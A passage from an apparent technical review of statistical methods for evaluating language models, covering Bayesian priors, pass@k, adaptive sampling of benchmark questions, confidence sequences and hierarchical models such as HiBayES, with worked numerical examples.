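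An exact match is also a strict standard, since a single swap between two nearly equal models counts as failure. Rankings become roughly right much sooner. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, pooled the four contests and compared the 80-run ranking of the 20 configurations with rankings from fewer runs. The average rank correlation was 0.967 after one run and 0.992 after eight. A few runs may be enough to identify which models are near the top, but separating two closely matched models may take hundreds.

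### What pass@k measures

The Case Western team recommends replacing pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k runs, for three reasons. First, it is noisy when k is close to the number of runs. With eight runs, for instance, a single success raises a question's pass@8 from 0% to 100%, regardless of the other seven results. Second, its error bars usually come from the bootstrap, which is unreliable on small samples. Third, it doesn't allow partial credit.

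The first reason is sound, but the convergence test exaggerates it. The reference ranking is based on average accuracy over 80 runs, which is also the ranking Bayes@N produces after 80 runs, whereas pass@k measures something different. Suppose model A always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, while model B has a 45% chance on every question. A has the higher average accuracy, 50% against 45%, but B has the higher pass@2, 1 − 0.55², or about 70%, against 50%, so more runs would not make the two rankings agree.

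In the team's coin simulation, all the measures eventually produced the same ranking, but this doesn't always happen with real models. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 72 ranking methods on the same 20 configurations. It measured agreement by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Even with all 80 runs, the pass@2 ranking on HMMT had a tau of 0.937 with the accuracy ranking, so about six of the 190 pairs of models were in the opposite order. A fairer test of stability would compare pass@k rankings from fewer runs with the pass@k ranking from all 80.

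In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri and colleagues treat the measures as complementary. For k runs, they report the chance of at least one success, at least two, and so on up to k. The first is pass@k, the last is pass^k, and their average is the ordinary success rate. On the 120 pooled questions, the strongest model averaged 75.6%. It solved 91.7% of the questions at least once in 80 runs and 43.3% every time.

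The 91.7% figure matters to a user who can recognise a right answer, for example by running a program against tests. Without such a check, much of the benefit is lost. Taking the most common of the model's 80 answers to each question gave 78.3% accuracy.

The objection about error bars is also weaker now. The current software includes a credible interval for pass@k, and the later paper derives Bayesian estimates for all the measures from the same posteriors that Bayes@N uses.

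### A perfect score and an estimate of 67%

If a model solves all 30 problems in a single run, each problem has a Beta(2, 1) posterior with a mean of 2/3, so Bayes@N estimates the average success rate at 67%. The standard deviation of this estimate is 4.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 58% to 75%.

A true average of 75% on these questions is hard to reconcile with the result. A model with that average would solve all 30 in fewer than one in 5,000 runs, no matter how its success rate varied from question to question.

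The cause is a strong prior that nobody chose deliberately. A flat prior on one question allows any success rate from 0% to 100%. But when 30 rates vary independently, the high ones and the low ones largely cancel, and the prior for their average has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of

√(1 / (12 × 30)) = 0.053

Before seeing any answers, the evaluator is therefore about 95% sure that the model's average lies between 40% and 60%. The prior probability that it exceeds 70% is about 1 in 19,000. A flat prior on the average itself would make that probability 30%.

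Adding questions makes this worse. With 300 questions, the prior standard deviation falls to 1.7 points. A perfect single run would still give an estimate of 67%, with a narrower interval of 64% to 69%.

The single flat prior from the earlier sections treats all 30 marks as evidence about one overall rate, so 30 out of 30 gives Beta(31, 1), with a mean of 97% and an interval from 89% to almost 100%. Under the independent priors, by contrast, solving 29 problems does not change the estimated chance of solving the thirtieth. Hierarchical models avoid this by using the results on each question to help estimate the chances of solving the others.

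The problem also affects imperfect scores. The model that averaged 75.6% over 80 runs would typically solve about that share of the 120 questions in any one run. From that run alone, Bayes@N would estimate its success rate at 59%, with an interval from 54% to 63%. More runs reduce the pull towards 50%, but slowly. A model that solved all 30 problems in each of ten runs would still have an estimate of 92%, with an interval from 89% to 94%.

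The pull cancels out of the z-score only if two models have the same number of runs, because it then shrinks μ and σ by the same factor. Suppose one model solves 27 of the 30 problems in its only run, and another solves each problem nine times in ten runs. Both have an accuracy of 90%, but their estimates are 63% and 83%. The z-score is 4.3, so the rule would rank the second model higher with near certainty. Models could easily end up with unequal numbers of runs, because the team suggests adding runs only where they are needed.

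Finer categories strengthen the prior further. One of the team's schemes has eight categories, so the flat prior adds eight imaginary runs to each question. A flat prior can also inflate estimates of pass@k. If a model fails a question in all ten runs, its estimated pass@10 on that question is still 48%. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, instead estimate the prior from the results on all tasks together.

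Reporting average accuracy with the rescaled σ removes the pull, but the interval can again extend past 100%. For the perfect single run, the average is 100% with a standard deviation of 13 points, so the bell-curve interval runs from 75% to 125%.

### Earlier results as a prior

The prior can also come from real data. If a developer has already tested an older version of a model, the evaluator can add its results to the counts. With D old runs and N new ones per question, right-or-wrong marks give

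μ = (1 + N × a_new + D × a_old) / (N + D + 2)

Each old run therefore counts as much as a new one. *Don't Pass@k* suggests other sources of old runs, such as a base model when testing its fine-tuned version, or a full-precision model when testing a compressed copy.

The team tried this on eight simulated models. They created an updated version of each by slightly changing the distribution its success rates were drawn from. The old and new rankings were similar, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.88, but the order changed in about 86% of updates. The team then ranked the updated models using 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 old runs per question as the prior.

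With very few new runs, the old results made the ranking more accurate. As new runs accumulated, the larger priors began to hurt accuracy, and with 16 old runs the ranking ended up less accurate than with a flat prior. Old results reduce noise, but they also bias the ranking towards an order that may no longer be true. The reduction in noise outweighs the bias when new runs are scarce, but with plenty of new runs there is little noise left to remove and the bias remains. The team has no rule yet for choosing D, and warns that people could pick a prior to make a model look better.

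Hariri and colleagues tested a related idea on the real models in their comparison of ranking methods. Their prior came from one greedy run per question, in which the model always chooses its most probable next word. They combined this prior with one ordinary run and compared the resulting ranking with the 80-run reference.

| Contest | Change in agreement (Kendall's tau) | Reduction in its standard deviation |
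|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +0.020 | 42% |
| AIME 2025 | +0.008 | 17% |
| HMMT 2025 | −0.022 | 16% |
| BrUMO 2025 | +0.049 | 52% |

The rankings became more stable everywhere, but on HMMT they became less accurate. Some of the stability is automatic because every resample includes the same greedy run, so half the data never changes. With all four contests pooled, the greedy prior lowered the agreement from 0.865 to 0.786. Some models do relatively better with greedy choices than with ordinary sampling, and the prior favours them. The researchers recommend checking on a small pilot sample that the two kinds of run rank models similarly, and using a flat prior if they don't.

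### More runs, the same thirty questions

Under any prior, σ shrinks towards zero as runs accumulate, because θ here is the average success rate on these particular 30 problems. The interval does not include data noise, the variation due to which problems the contest included.

In the simulation with 199 runs per question, prediction noise fell to about 0.6 points for each of the two close models. By a rough calculation from the same figures, using a different 30 questions of the same kind would change either model's true average by nearly 4 points. The evaluator could therefore be 95% sure which model was better on these 30 questions and still know little about which would score higher on another set.

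After 80 runs per question, the z-score rule placed gpt-oss-20b at high effort two ranks above OpenThinker2-32B on AIME 2025 but four ranks below it on BrUMO. Both results may be correct for their own 30 problems, but neither establishes which model is better at competition mathematics.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measures how far repeated runs can narrow confidence intervals for code, using 16 models that attempted 99 programming problems five times each. For conclusions about new problems, even unlimited runs would narrow the intervals by only 2% to 23%, depending on the model, with a median of 14%.

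Testing a model on new problems is often more informative than repeating runs on the same ones. The later work by Hariri and colleagues includes 186 problems from five contests held in 2025 and 2026. If these problems varied as much as those in the simulation, one run on each would estimate a model's success rate on similar new problems about as precisely as 199 runs on each of 30 problems, which would take 5,970 runs in total.

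## Choosing which agent tasks to run again

Bayes@N gives every question the same number of runs. Many of those runs go to tasks whose outcome is already clear, and each run can take an agent many steps. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that decides after each run which question to try next. The paper first appeared in November 2025, and an extended version in 2026 added tests on agents. The researchers used four benchmarks.

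| Benchmark | Questions | Model | What counts as a success | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 27 | GPT-5.4 nano with web search | a right answer | 90% |
| ALFWorld | 15 | GPT-5.4 mini | completing a simulated household task | 90% |
| MT-Bench | 80 | GPT-4o mini against GPT-4.1 nano | an AI judge prefers GPT-4o mini | 75% |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | GPT-4o mini | refusing a harmful request | 95% |

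The threshold ν (nu) is the success rate above which the evaluator considers a question reliably solved. The evaluator chooses it to suit the intended use.

### Three summaries from the same posteriors

As in Bayes@N, each question j has its own success rate θ_j and its own Beta posterior. Kher and colleagues combine these posteriors into three summaries: the average of the θ_j, the lowest θ_j, and the number of questions whose θ_j exceeds ν.

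The evaluator estimates the average and the lowest rate using 10,000 draws from each posterior, as with the F1 score. This takes less than a second and needs no further runs of the model.

The count has an exact distribution. For each question, the evaluator first calculates

g_j = P(θ_j > ν | data)

which is the area under that question's Beta curve to the right of ν. Each question is then like a biased coin that lands heads with probability g_j, and the count is the number of heads. This number follows the Poisson binomial distribution, which extends the ordinary binomial to coins with different biases. Suppose three questions have g = 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The probability that none exceeds the threshold is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 4%. The probabilities of one, two and three are 41%, 46% and 9%. The mean of the count is the sum of the g_j, here 1.6, and its variance is

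Var(count) = Σ_j g_j (1 − g_j)

A question contributes most to the variance when g_j is 0.5 and almost nothing when g_j is close to 0 or 1.

### Seventeen passes and six reliable questions

In a single run at temperature zero, the GAIA agent answered 17 of the 27 questions correctly, or 63%. Repeated runs at temperature 1 gave a posterior for the average success rate centred on 54%. The most likely number of questions with a success rate above 90% was six. Kher and colleagues compare this with the 17 correct answers and conclude that a single run overstates reliability. They give a posterior probability of less than one in 100 million that 17 or more questions have a success rate above 90%.

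But the 17 passes can't be compared directly with the six highly reliable questions, because an agent that solves a question only 60% of the time will still usually pass it in a single run. If the agent solved six questions 97% of the time and averaged 42% on the other 21, its overall average would be 54%, and it would pass 14 or 15 questions in a typical run. The single run's 17 passes are two or three more than that. The difference could be luck, since the number of passes can vary between runs with a standard deviation of up to 2.6, or it could come from the different temperature. The single run's 63% is outside the 95% credible interval, but that interval is for the agent's long-run average, and a single run can fall further from that average.

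The count also depends on how many runs each question has had. Under a flat prior, if the agent solves a question in all of 15 runs, the probability that its success rate on that question exceeds 90% is still only 81%. Reaching 95% would take 28 successes in a row. With few runs per question, the expected count can therefore be well below the number of questions the agent solves reliably.

On MT-Bench, GPT-4o mini won 41 of 80 comparisons with GPT-4.1 nano in the single run, and the posterior for the average was also near one half. This average hid large differences between prompts. The judge preferred GPT-4o mini more than 75% of the time on about 23 prompts, and preferred GPT-4.1 nano as consistently on about 20 others. A user could gain by sending each kind of request to the model that handles it better.

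The lowest success rate on any task matters when a single failure would be serious. Running each task once cannot estimate it, because any failure sets the estimate to zero. On JailbreakBench, there was a 90% probability that the model refused at least one of the harmful prompts less than 2% of the time, so anyone who found that prompt would nearly always get an answer. On ALFWorld, the agent failed four of the 15 tasks in the single run, but it solved two of those four in at least 10 of 15 repeated runs. There was a 90% probability that even the hardest task had a success rate of at least 3%, in which case an agent that could retry until it succeeded would eventually complete every task.

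With many questions, the priors alone can lower the estimate of the lowest rate. If a model refused all 100 harmful prompts in each of 50 runs, independent flat priors would still give the worst prompt a median refusal rate of about 91%, because the minimum is whichever of the 100 uncertain rates happens to be lowest.

### The greedy rule and Thompson sampling

Kher and colleagues choose the next question by how much one more run is expected to reduce the variance of the count. They treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and learns about each from its payouts. Here the machines are questions and the payout is information. The procedure is:

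1. Give every question a prior.
2. For each question, calculate g as it stands, g₊ as it would be after one more success, and g₋ as it would be after one more failure.
3. Calculate the expected fall in variance, using a value t for the question's chance of success: g(1 − g) − [t × g₊(1 − g₊) + (1 − t) × g₋(1 − g₋)].
4. Run the question with the largest expected fall, update its posterior and return to step 2.

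The two versions of the method differ only in how they set t. The greedy rule sets t to the posterior mean. Thompson sampling, named after a 1933 paper by William Thompson, draws t at random from the posterior, so it sometimes selects questions that the greedy rule would not.

Suppose an agent has tried two tasks four times each, solving task A every time and task B once. The calculation below uses flat priors and a threshold of 90%.

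| | Task A (4 of 4) | Task B (1 of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 83% | 33% |
| Probability that θ > 90% | 41% | 0.05% |
| The same after one more success | 47% | 0.13% |
| The same after one more failure | 11% | 0.01% |
| Variance now | 0.242 | 0.0005 |
| Expected fall in variance | 0.017 | less than 0.000001 |

The greedy rule runs task A, even though task B's success rate is less certain, with a posterior standard deviation of 18 percentage points against 14 for task A. B's rate is almost certainly below 90%, so another run of B would not usefully improve the estimate of the count. Running B would be better for estimating the average success rate. The method's savings therefore apply to the summary the rule was designed for.

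Most of the expected fall in variance comes from the possibility that A fails. Another success would move its probability closer to one half and slightly increase the variance. If Thompson sampling draws a t above about 95% for A, the variance is expected to rise, and the method will usually run B instead. This happens in about 22% of draws. In the experiments, the greedy rule was slightly more efficient than Thompson sampling, which suggests that the extra exploration was not worthwhile.

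After adaptive sampling, the evaluator must not pool all the runs into one success rate. If one task has 9 successes in 18 runs and another has 2 in 2, the pooled rate is 55%, but the average of the two tasks' rates is 75%.

### How many runs the method saves

The baseline was round-robin sampling, which runs every question in turn. On GAIA, the greedy rule came within an average of half a question of the final expected count after about 8 runs per question, while round-robin needed about 14. Overall, Kher and colleagues report that the greedy rule needed 43–44% fewer runs on the two agent benchmarks and more than 50% fewer on MT-Bench. They also calculated how soon the greedy rule matches the accuracy that round-robin reaches at the end of the test. By this measure, it needed 40% fewer runs on GAIA, 47% fewer on ALFWorld and 48% fewer on MT-Bench.

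On JailbreakBench, the greedy rule saved nothing at the 95% threshold. The model refused nearly every prompt nearly every time, so most prompts needed many runs to confirm that their refusal rates were above 95%, and there was no reason to prioritize any of them. At thresholds of 80% or lower, a few runs were enough to show that these prompts were above the threshold, and the rule saved 54–84%. In simulations with known success rates, adaptive sampling likewise helped when half the questions had rates near 100% and half had rates of 75%, but it made no difference when all the questions had similar rates.

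These savings measure how quickly each method reaches the posterior it would have after using every stored run. Kher and colleagues collected the runs in advance, 20 per question on the agent benchmarks, and replayed them in 1,000 simulated tests. After ten runs per question, round-robin's error relative to the final posterior was 3.4 times the greedy rule's on GAIA and 3.0 times on ALFWorld. When the researchers measured error against a simpler reference, the number of questions whose observed success rate exceeded the threshold, the ratios fell to 1.11 and 1.02. They attribute the smaller advantage to noise in this reference, which classifies each question from 20 runs.

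However, the replay makes the greedy rule look better than it is. Once the rule has used all 20 stored runs of a doubtful question, its posterior for that question exactly matches the final one. With an unlimited supply of new runs, some doubt would remain. There is therefore good evidence that the greedy rule reaches the final answer sooner, but weaker evidence that it gets closer to the truth on agent tasks.

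The prior can matter more than the sampling rule. If a model refuses a prompt in all of the first five runs, the probability that its refusal rate on that prompt exceeds 95% is 26% under a flat prior and 89% under Beta(0.1, 0.1), which favours rates near 0% and 100%. Kher and colleagues tried five priors between these two. After an average of five runs per prompt, the average error in the JailbreakBench count was larger under the worst prior than under the best by about 60 of the 100 prompts with round-robin and 70 with the greedy rule. On GAIA, the differences were 3.3 and 2.6 questions.

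The method can also compare two systems. In a simulation with 50 questions and an average of half a run per question for each system, round-robin identified the better system 73% of the time. A joint greedy rule, which always runs both systems on the same question, raised this to 84%. A greedy rule that chose separately for each system reached 92%, but it almost never gave the two systems the same number of runs on every question. The researchers prefer the joint rule because unequal numbers of runs can create part of the estimated difference between the systems.

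### Why adaptive sampling leaves the posterior unchanged

Choosing which tasks to run again based on earlier results biases ordinary averages. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success on a task, and the evaluator runs it a second time only if the first run succeeds. The recorded success rate is 0% if the first run fails and averages 75% if it succeeds, so the expected rate is 37.5%. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains that further runs correct a lucky start, but an unlucky start goes uncorrected because the task isn't run again. If the evaluator instead runs the task again only after a failure, the bias is upward and the expected rate is 62.5%. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that favouring promising options lowers their averages, while stopping at a favourable moment raises them.

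The posterior needs no correction for either practice. Under adaptive sampling, the probability of the whole record is a product over runs, and each run contributes

P(choosing question j | earlier results) × (θ_j for a success, or 1 − θ_j for a failure)

The first factor depends on the earlier results but not on the unknown success rates θ, so it cancels when Bayes' rule divides by the total probability of the data. Du, Nair and Janson (2025) use this fact in their proofs in *Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data*. The decision to stop also cancels, because once the results are known, θ does not affect whether a fixed stopping rule ends the testing. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018) give a short proof in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*.

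Confidence intervals and p-values lack this property because they depend on what could have happened in other tests. In the earlier comparison of a new model with a 70% baseline, an evaluator who fixes the test at 20 questions and requires p < 0.05 will wrongly declare a 70% model better in 3.5% of tests. If the evaluator checks after every question and stops as soon as p < 0.05, the error rate rises to 8.3% by the twentieth question and keeps growing on longer tests.

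The Bayesian evaluator can make this kind of error too. If the evaluator uses a flat prior and stops once the posterior probability that θ exceeds 70% reaches 95%, a model at exactly 70% would meet this condition within 20 questions in 11% of tests. The posterior instead guarantees that if the evaluator tested many models whose true rates followed the prior, at least 95% of those declared better than 70% would be. Hendriksen and colleagues call this property calibration and prove that it holds under any stopping rule, as long as the prior does not depend on the rule.

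The conclusion then depends on the prior, which people often choose more for convenience than because it matches their beliefs. Kher and colleagues use the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), in their sequential experiments. It makes a success rate within one percentage point of 0% or 100% ten times as probable as one between 49% and 51%. In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, de Heide and Grünwald (2017) report that they asked Bayesians who would use this prior in a test to take a bet based on those odds, and most declined. The usual derivation of the prior also assumes a fixed number of runs. An evaluator can still use Beta(½, ½) as an ordinary prior, but can't call it the neutral choice for an adaptive test.

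De Heide and Grünwald also simulated tests in which the true effect was fixed at one plausible value instead of drawn from the prior. The posterior odds were only slightly wrong when the sample size was set in advance, but they were considerably too high on average when sampling stopped once the odds reached 10 to 1.

A wrong model can do more damage than a wrong prior. In one experiment, Kher and colleagues estimated how often AI judges would give the top score to each of 100 answers. One judge tended to split its scores between the two ends of the scale, which a model based on a single bell curve cannot represent. Adaptive sampling concentrated on the answers with split scores, and the bell-curve model's 90% credible intervals contained the true count in only 13–23% of tests. The intervals from a more flexible Dirichlet model contained it in 98–100%.

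More data may not solve the problem. Du and colleagues prove that the prior's influence eventually disappears under adaptive sampling, but this can be extremely slow for options the algorithm rarely chooses. They also show that in some adaptive designs, credible intervals fall short of their stated coverage even with unlimited data.

### Confidence sequences

Evaluators who want to check results as they arrive can also use a frequentist method, the confidence sequence. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after each run, with a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true value. The evaluator can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, and doesn't need a prior.

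The cost is width. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple version, in which the interval after n results is the observed average plus or minus

b_n = √(ln(2/δ_n) / (2n)), with δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²)

All possible stopping points share the total permitted error δ, here 0.05, with later ones getting less. After 20 questions, b_n is 50 percentage points, so a score of 85% gives an interval from 35% to 100%. After 100 questions, b_n is still 26 points. For the 20-question test, the Wilson interval of 64% to 95% is much narrower, but it allows checking the results only once.

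Betting methods give narrower confidence sequences. For each candidate value of θ, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against that value at odds that would be fair if it were true. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the evaluator rules out a candidate once the gambler has 20 units. Suppose the gambler tests 70% by betting that the true value is 85%. Each right answer multiplies the money by 0.85/0.70, and each wrong one by 0.15/0.30. After 17 right answers and 3 wrong ones, the gambler has 3.4 units, far short of the 20 needed to rule out 70%.

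That figure is also the Bayes factor for 85% against 70%. Used this way, it limits false positives at the 70% baseline even if 85% was a poor guess. *Safe Testing* (2019) compares the prior in such a test to "hope" instead of "belief", because a good prior makes the test more sensitive and a bad one only delays the result.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, build betting sequences for a new model's average score on a fixed benchmark. They use earlier models' results to predict which questions will be most informative. If the predictions are wrong, the sequences remain valid but narrow more slowly. In some of the paper's experiments, choosing questions uniformly at random worked better than the adaptive rules.

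### Choosing questions from other models' results

Kher and colleagues' method needs no data from other models, but it has to run every question at least a few times. *BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, Google DeepMind, July 2026) is designed to skip most of the questions. It estimates a new model's score on a full benchmark from its results on a subset of the questions, using the complete results of earlier models, called reference models.

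BayesAME puts questions on which every reference model had the same result into one group. The new model has an unknown ability θ_b on each group b, and the prior mean of θ_b is the reference models' average score there. For right-or-wrong marks, the prior covariance between two groups is

α × e^(−β × s)

where s is the share of reference models that solved one group and failed the other, and the method estimates α and β from the answers so far. If the reference models nearly always solved or failed two questions together, a success on one raises the expected score on the other.

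At each step, the method picks the question expected to most reduce uncertainty about the full score. It stops once the estimate has moved by less than a chosen amount over the last 30 questions and the 95% credible interval is narrower than a chosen width. If many questions share the same pattern of results, the groups are too coarse to guide the choice, so the method picks questions at random.

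Cordero Encinar and colleagues tested the method on seven benchmarks. The figures below combine the errors at all subset sizes, with more weight on larger subsets. Lower figures are better.

| Test | Plain average, random questions | BayesAME estimate, random questions | BayesAME estimate, chosen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 76.5 | 66.4 | 61.5 |
| GPQA, new models stronger than the references | 81.7 | 72.7 | 68.9 |
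| MMLU-Pro | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, scored by the probability given to the right answer | 27.8 | 17.1 | 13.1 |

About two thirds of the improvement on GPQA came from the better estimate and one third from choosing the questions. When answers were marked right or wrong, the method fell back on random selection in seven of the twelve tests, including MMLU-Pro. Scoring by probability makes identical patterns rarer, so active selection can work more often. However, evaluators need access to those probabilities.

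The second row is relevant to the warning from Zhang and colleagues that such methods fail when new models are stronger than old ones. BayesAME kept its advantage over the plain average in these tests, while several rival methods had errors at least four times as large as the plain average's. The researchers measured the size of the errors but not how often the credible intervals contained the full score, and an evaluator who relies on the stopping rule needs to know both.

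BayesAME also treats the new model's score on each question as fixed, so its interval shrinks to zero width after the model has tried every question once. The agent usually solved two of the four ALFWorld tasks that it failed in its single run. BayesAME would record both as failures and give no reason to run them again.

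## Sharing information across tasks with hierarchical models

Bayes@N and the sequential method of Kher and colleagues update each question's prior only on runs of that question. This is why a model that solved all 30 problems in a single run received an estimate of just 67%. A hierarchical model also uses the results on the other questions. It assumes the success rates on all questions or tasks come from a shared distribution, which the evaluator estimates from the full set of results.

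### Partial pooling

Suppose an agent has an average success rate of 60% over a large set of tasks, and it succeeded in 4 of 4 runs at task A and 40 of 40 runs at task B. Treating the tasks as unrelated gives an estimate of 100% for both A and B, while treating all the tasks in the set as identical gives 60% for both. Neither approach is sensible, because four successes could easily be luck, whereas forty are strong evidence that the agent's success rate at task B is well above 60%.

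Partial pooling is the compromise between the two. Suppose the distribution that best fits the results on all tasks is Beta(6, 4), which has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The evaluator uses it as the prior for each task. Task A's posterior is then Beta(10, 4), with a mean of 71%, and task B's is Beta(46, 4), with a mean of 92%. These means are weighted averages:

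estimate = w × (task's own rate) + (1 − w) × (overall rate), with w = n / (n + 10)

Here n is the number of runs at the task, and 10 is the sum of 6 and 4. The weight on the task's own result is 0.29 for A and 0.80 for B. The general rule, which *PEBS* (2026) applies to ratings from different human annotators, is

w = (variance between groups) / (variance between groups + sampling variance of the group's own result)

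If the tasks barely differ, w is close to 0 and every estimate moves to the overall rate. If a task has many runs, its sampling variance is small and w is close to 1. Shrinkage is the statistical term for the pull towards the overall rate.

Empirical Bayes estimates the shared distribution by picking the values of a and b that make the results on all tasks most probable, then treats Beta(a, b) as known. A fully Bayesian analysis puts a prior on a and b and averages over their possible values. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato and Akpinar, 2024) used empirical Bayes to estimate accuracy on topics with few questions, combining each topic's own average with a prediction based on the other topics. The combined estimate had a lower squared error than either part alone. Its confidence intervals were narrower than those from the topic's own average, with coverage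 close to the stated level.

The shared distribution can also predict pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, for more runs than the evaluator has made. Under Beta(6, 4), the chance of two successes in a row is 6/10 × 7/11, or 38%, and the chance of 60 in a row is about 0.01%. The naive method raises each task's observed success rate to the 60th power and averages the results. With five runs per task, about 13% of tasks would succeed every time and be counted as certain to succeed, so the naive estimate would also be about 13%.

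Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, tested this on stored results with 80 runs per question. They fitted a shared distribution to five runs per question and used it to predict two measures of success over 60 runs, pass^60 and the average of pass@1 to pass@60. On one collection of 30-problem mathematics tests, the average error was 4.8 points, against 12.9 for the naive method. On 3,600 science questions, it was 1.4 points, against 13.7. When each question already had at least k runs, the standard unbiased formulas for pass@k and pass^k were more accurate than the fitted distribution, so the distribution is useful for extrapolating to more runs than the evaluator has.

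### A logistic model with several levels

A single Beta distribution describes one level of grouping. Benchmark results often have several, because an evaluator may test many AI models on several types of task, each with many questions. Analysts then usually work with the log-odds of success, as the Rasch model does:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = μ + model + task + question

The baseline μ might be 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% success rate. The other terms raise or lower it for a particular AI model, type of task and question. If these terms are +0.8, −0.5 and −1.2, the total is −0.5 and the chance of success is 38%.

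Each kind of term has its own bell curve, centred on zero, with a standard deviation that the analyst estimates from the results. This standard deviation controls how much the statistical model pools information. If it is near zero for tasks, the model treats all types of task as equally hard, whereas if it is large, the estimate for each type stays close to its observed result.

### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published a framework and free software for such analyses. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends the framework even for evaluations with fewer than 20 results, and demonstrates it in three analyses of two datasets.

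The posterior has no simple formula, so the software uses Markov chain Monte Carlo. This method takes a random walk through possible values of all the unknowns, spending time near each value in proportion to its posterior probability. The analyst runs four separate walks and checks that they agree.

The first analysis uses one run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. For each domain j, with n_j questions, the core of the statistical model is

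right answers ~ Binomial(n_j, p_j)

ln(p_j / (1 − p_j)) ~ Normal(m, σ)

σ ~ HalfNormal(0.1)

where m is the overall log-odds, with a broad prior centred on zero. HalfNormal(0.1) is the positive half of a bell curve with standard deviation 0.1.

HiBayES estimated success rates of 47% for coding (95% credible interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%), both close to the raw scores. The overall rate moved much further from its raw value. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning, while HiBayES put the overall rate midway between the two domains.

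That change comes from giving the two domains equal weight, which does not require Bayesian statistics. Averaging 47% and 84% gives about 66%. Luettgau and colleagues reply that the standard error of such an average would be unreliable. But the usual formula works well for these two domains at this sample size, and gives a standard error of 0.7 points. It fails only if the evaluator wants to generalise to other domains, and two domains are too few for any method to do that well.

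The second analysis compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on the four benchmarks that supplied these questions. Conventional t-tests showed GPT-4o ahead on two, DS-1000 (coding) and BoolQ (reading). The hierarchical model gave the same result, with intervals of 34–40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 47–53% for GPT-4o on DS-1000, and 75–78% and 80–83% respectively on BoolQ. UK AISI's web summary, *HiBayES*, also describes the model's differences as similar to those from t-tests.

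Luettgau and colleagues stress that the ordinary standard errors were narrower than their credible intervals, but they compare one standard error with a 95% interval, which should be about twice as wide. With 1,000 questions and a score of 50%, the ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 53%, the same as their credible interval. On tests this large, the hierarchical model had little effect on the results for individual benchmarks.

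One of the framework's decision rules is also unsafe on small tests, because collecting less data on one model makes equivalence easier to claim. Under this rule, two AI models count as equivalent if the narrower credible interval lies entirely inside the wider one. If one model solves 10 of 20 questions and another solves 600 of 1,000, their intervals are roughly 30–70% and 57–63%. They would count as equivalent, although the first model's true rate could easily be 40%.

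### Comparing candidate models of the data

The third analysis uses the other dataset and is closer to the problem of scarce results. Four AI models attempted the 165 GAIA tasks, with ten runs per task in each setting, and two of them, o1 and o3-mini, ran at several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks the agents either always succeeded or always failed. Luettgau and colleagues compared three explanations of these results:

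- a binomial model with terms for AI model, difficulty and task, but none for reasoning effort
- the same model with reasoning effort added
- a beta-binomial model with reasoning effort, which also draws each success rate from a Beta distribution around the value that the other terms predict

The Beta distribution can pile up near 0% and 100%, which suits tasks that an agent always solves or always fails.

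The researchers chose between them using the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which estimates how well a statistical model would predict new data. WAIC averages each result's probability over the posterior draws, takes the logarithm of each average, and sums the logarithms to measure fit. It then subtracts a penalty for flexibility, which is the variance of each result's log-probability across the draws, summed over all results.

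The beta-binomial model performed best. This is good evidence for using beta-binomial models on agent tasks, but weaker evidence about reasoning effort, because the model differs from the simplest one both in being beta-binomial and in including reasoning effort. Testing a beta-binomial model without reasoning effort would have separated the two changes. The estimated effects are more direct evidence. More reasoning helped o3-mini at every difficulty level and o1 on easy and medium tasks. For o1 on hard tasks, the interval included zero, so it is unclear whether more reasoning had an effect.

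None of the three analyses checks accuracy on small samples against a known answer. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which uses the same software, does examine smaller amounts of agent data. Its estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resamples whole groups, but a strong prior can make estimates stable even when it is wrong. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray measured error instead. Their hierarchical model, which groups prompts with similar meanings, reduced the average error by 4% to 73% on tests of resistance to adversarial prompts when data were limited.

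### Fixed benchmarks and wider populations

NIST AI 800-3, the report mentioned at the start, uses similar equations to distinguish accuracy on a fixed set of questions (benchmark accuracy) from accuracy on the wider population of such questions (generalized accuracy). Suppose an AI model always solves 12 of 20 questions, solves four others half the time and never solves the last four. Its benchmark accuracy is 70%. With one run per question, the ordinary standard error is 10 points, but the score on these 20 questions has a standard deviation of only 5 points between runs. Ten runs per question reduce that to 1.6 points, but the standard error for generalized accuracy falls only to about 9 points, because more runs don't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

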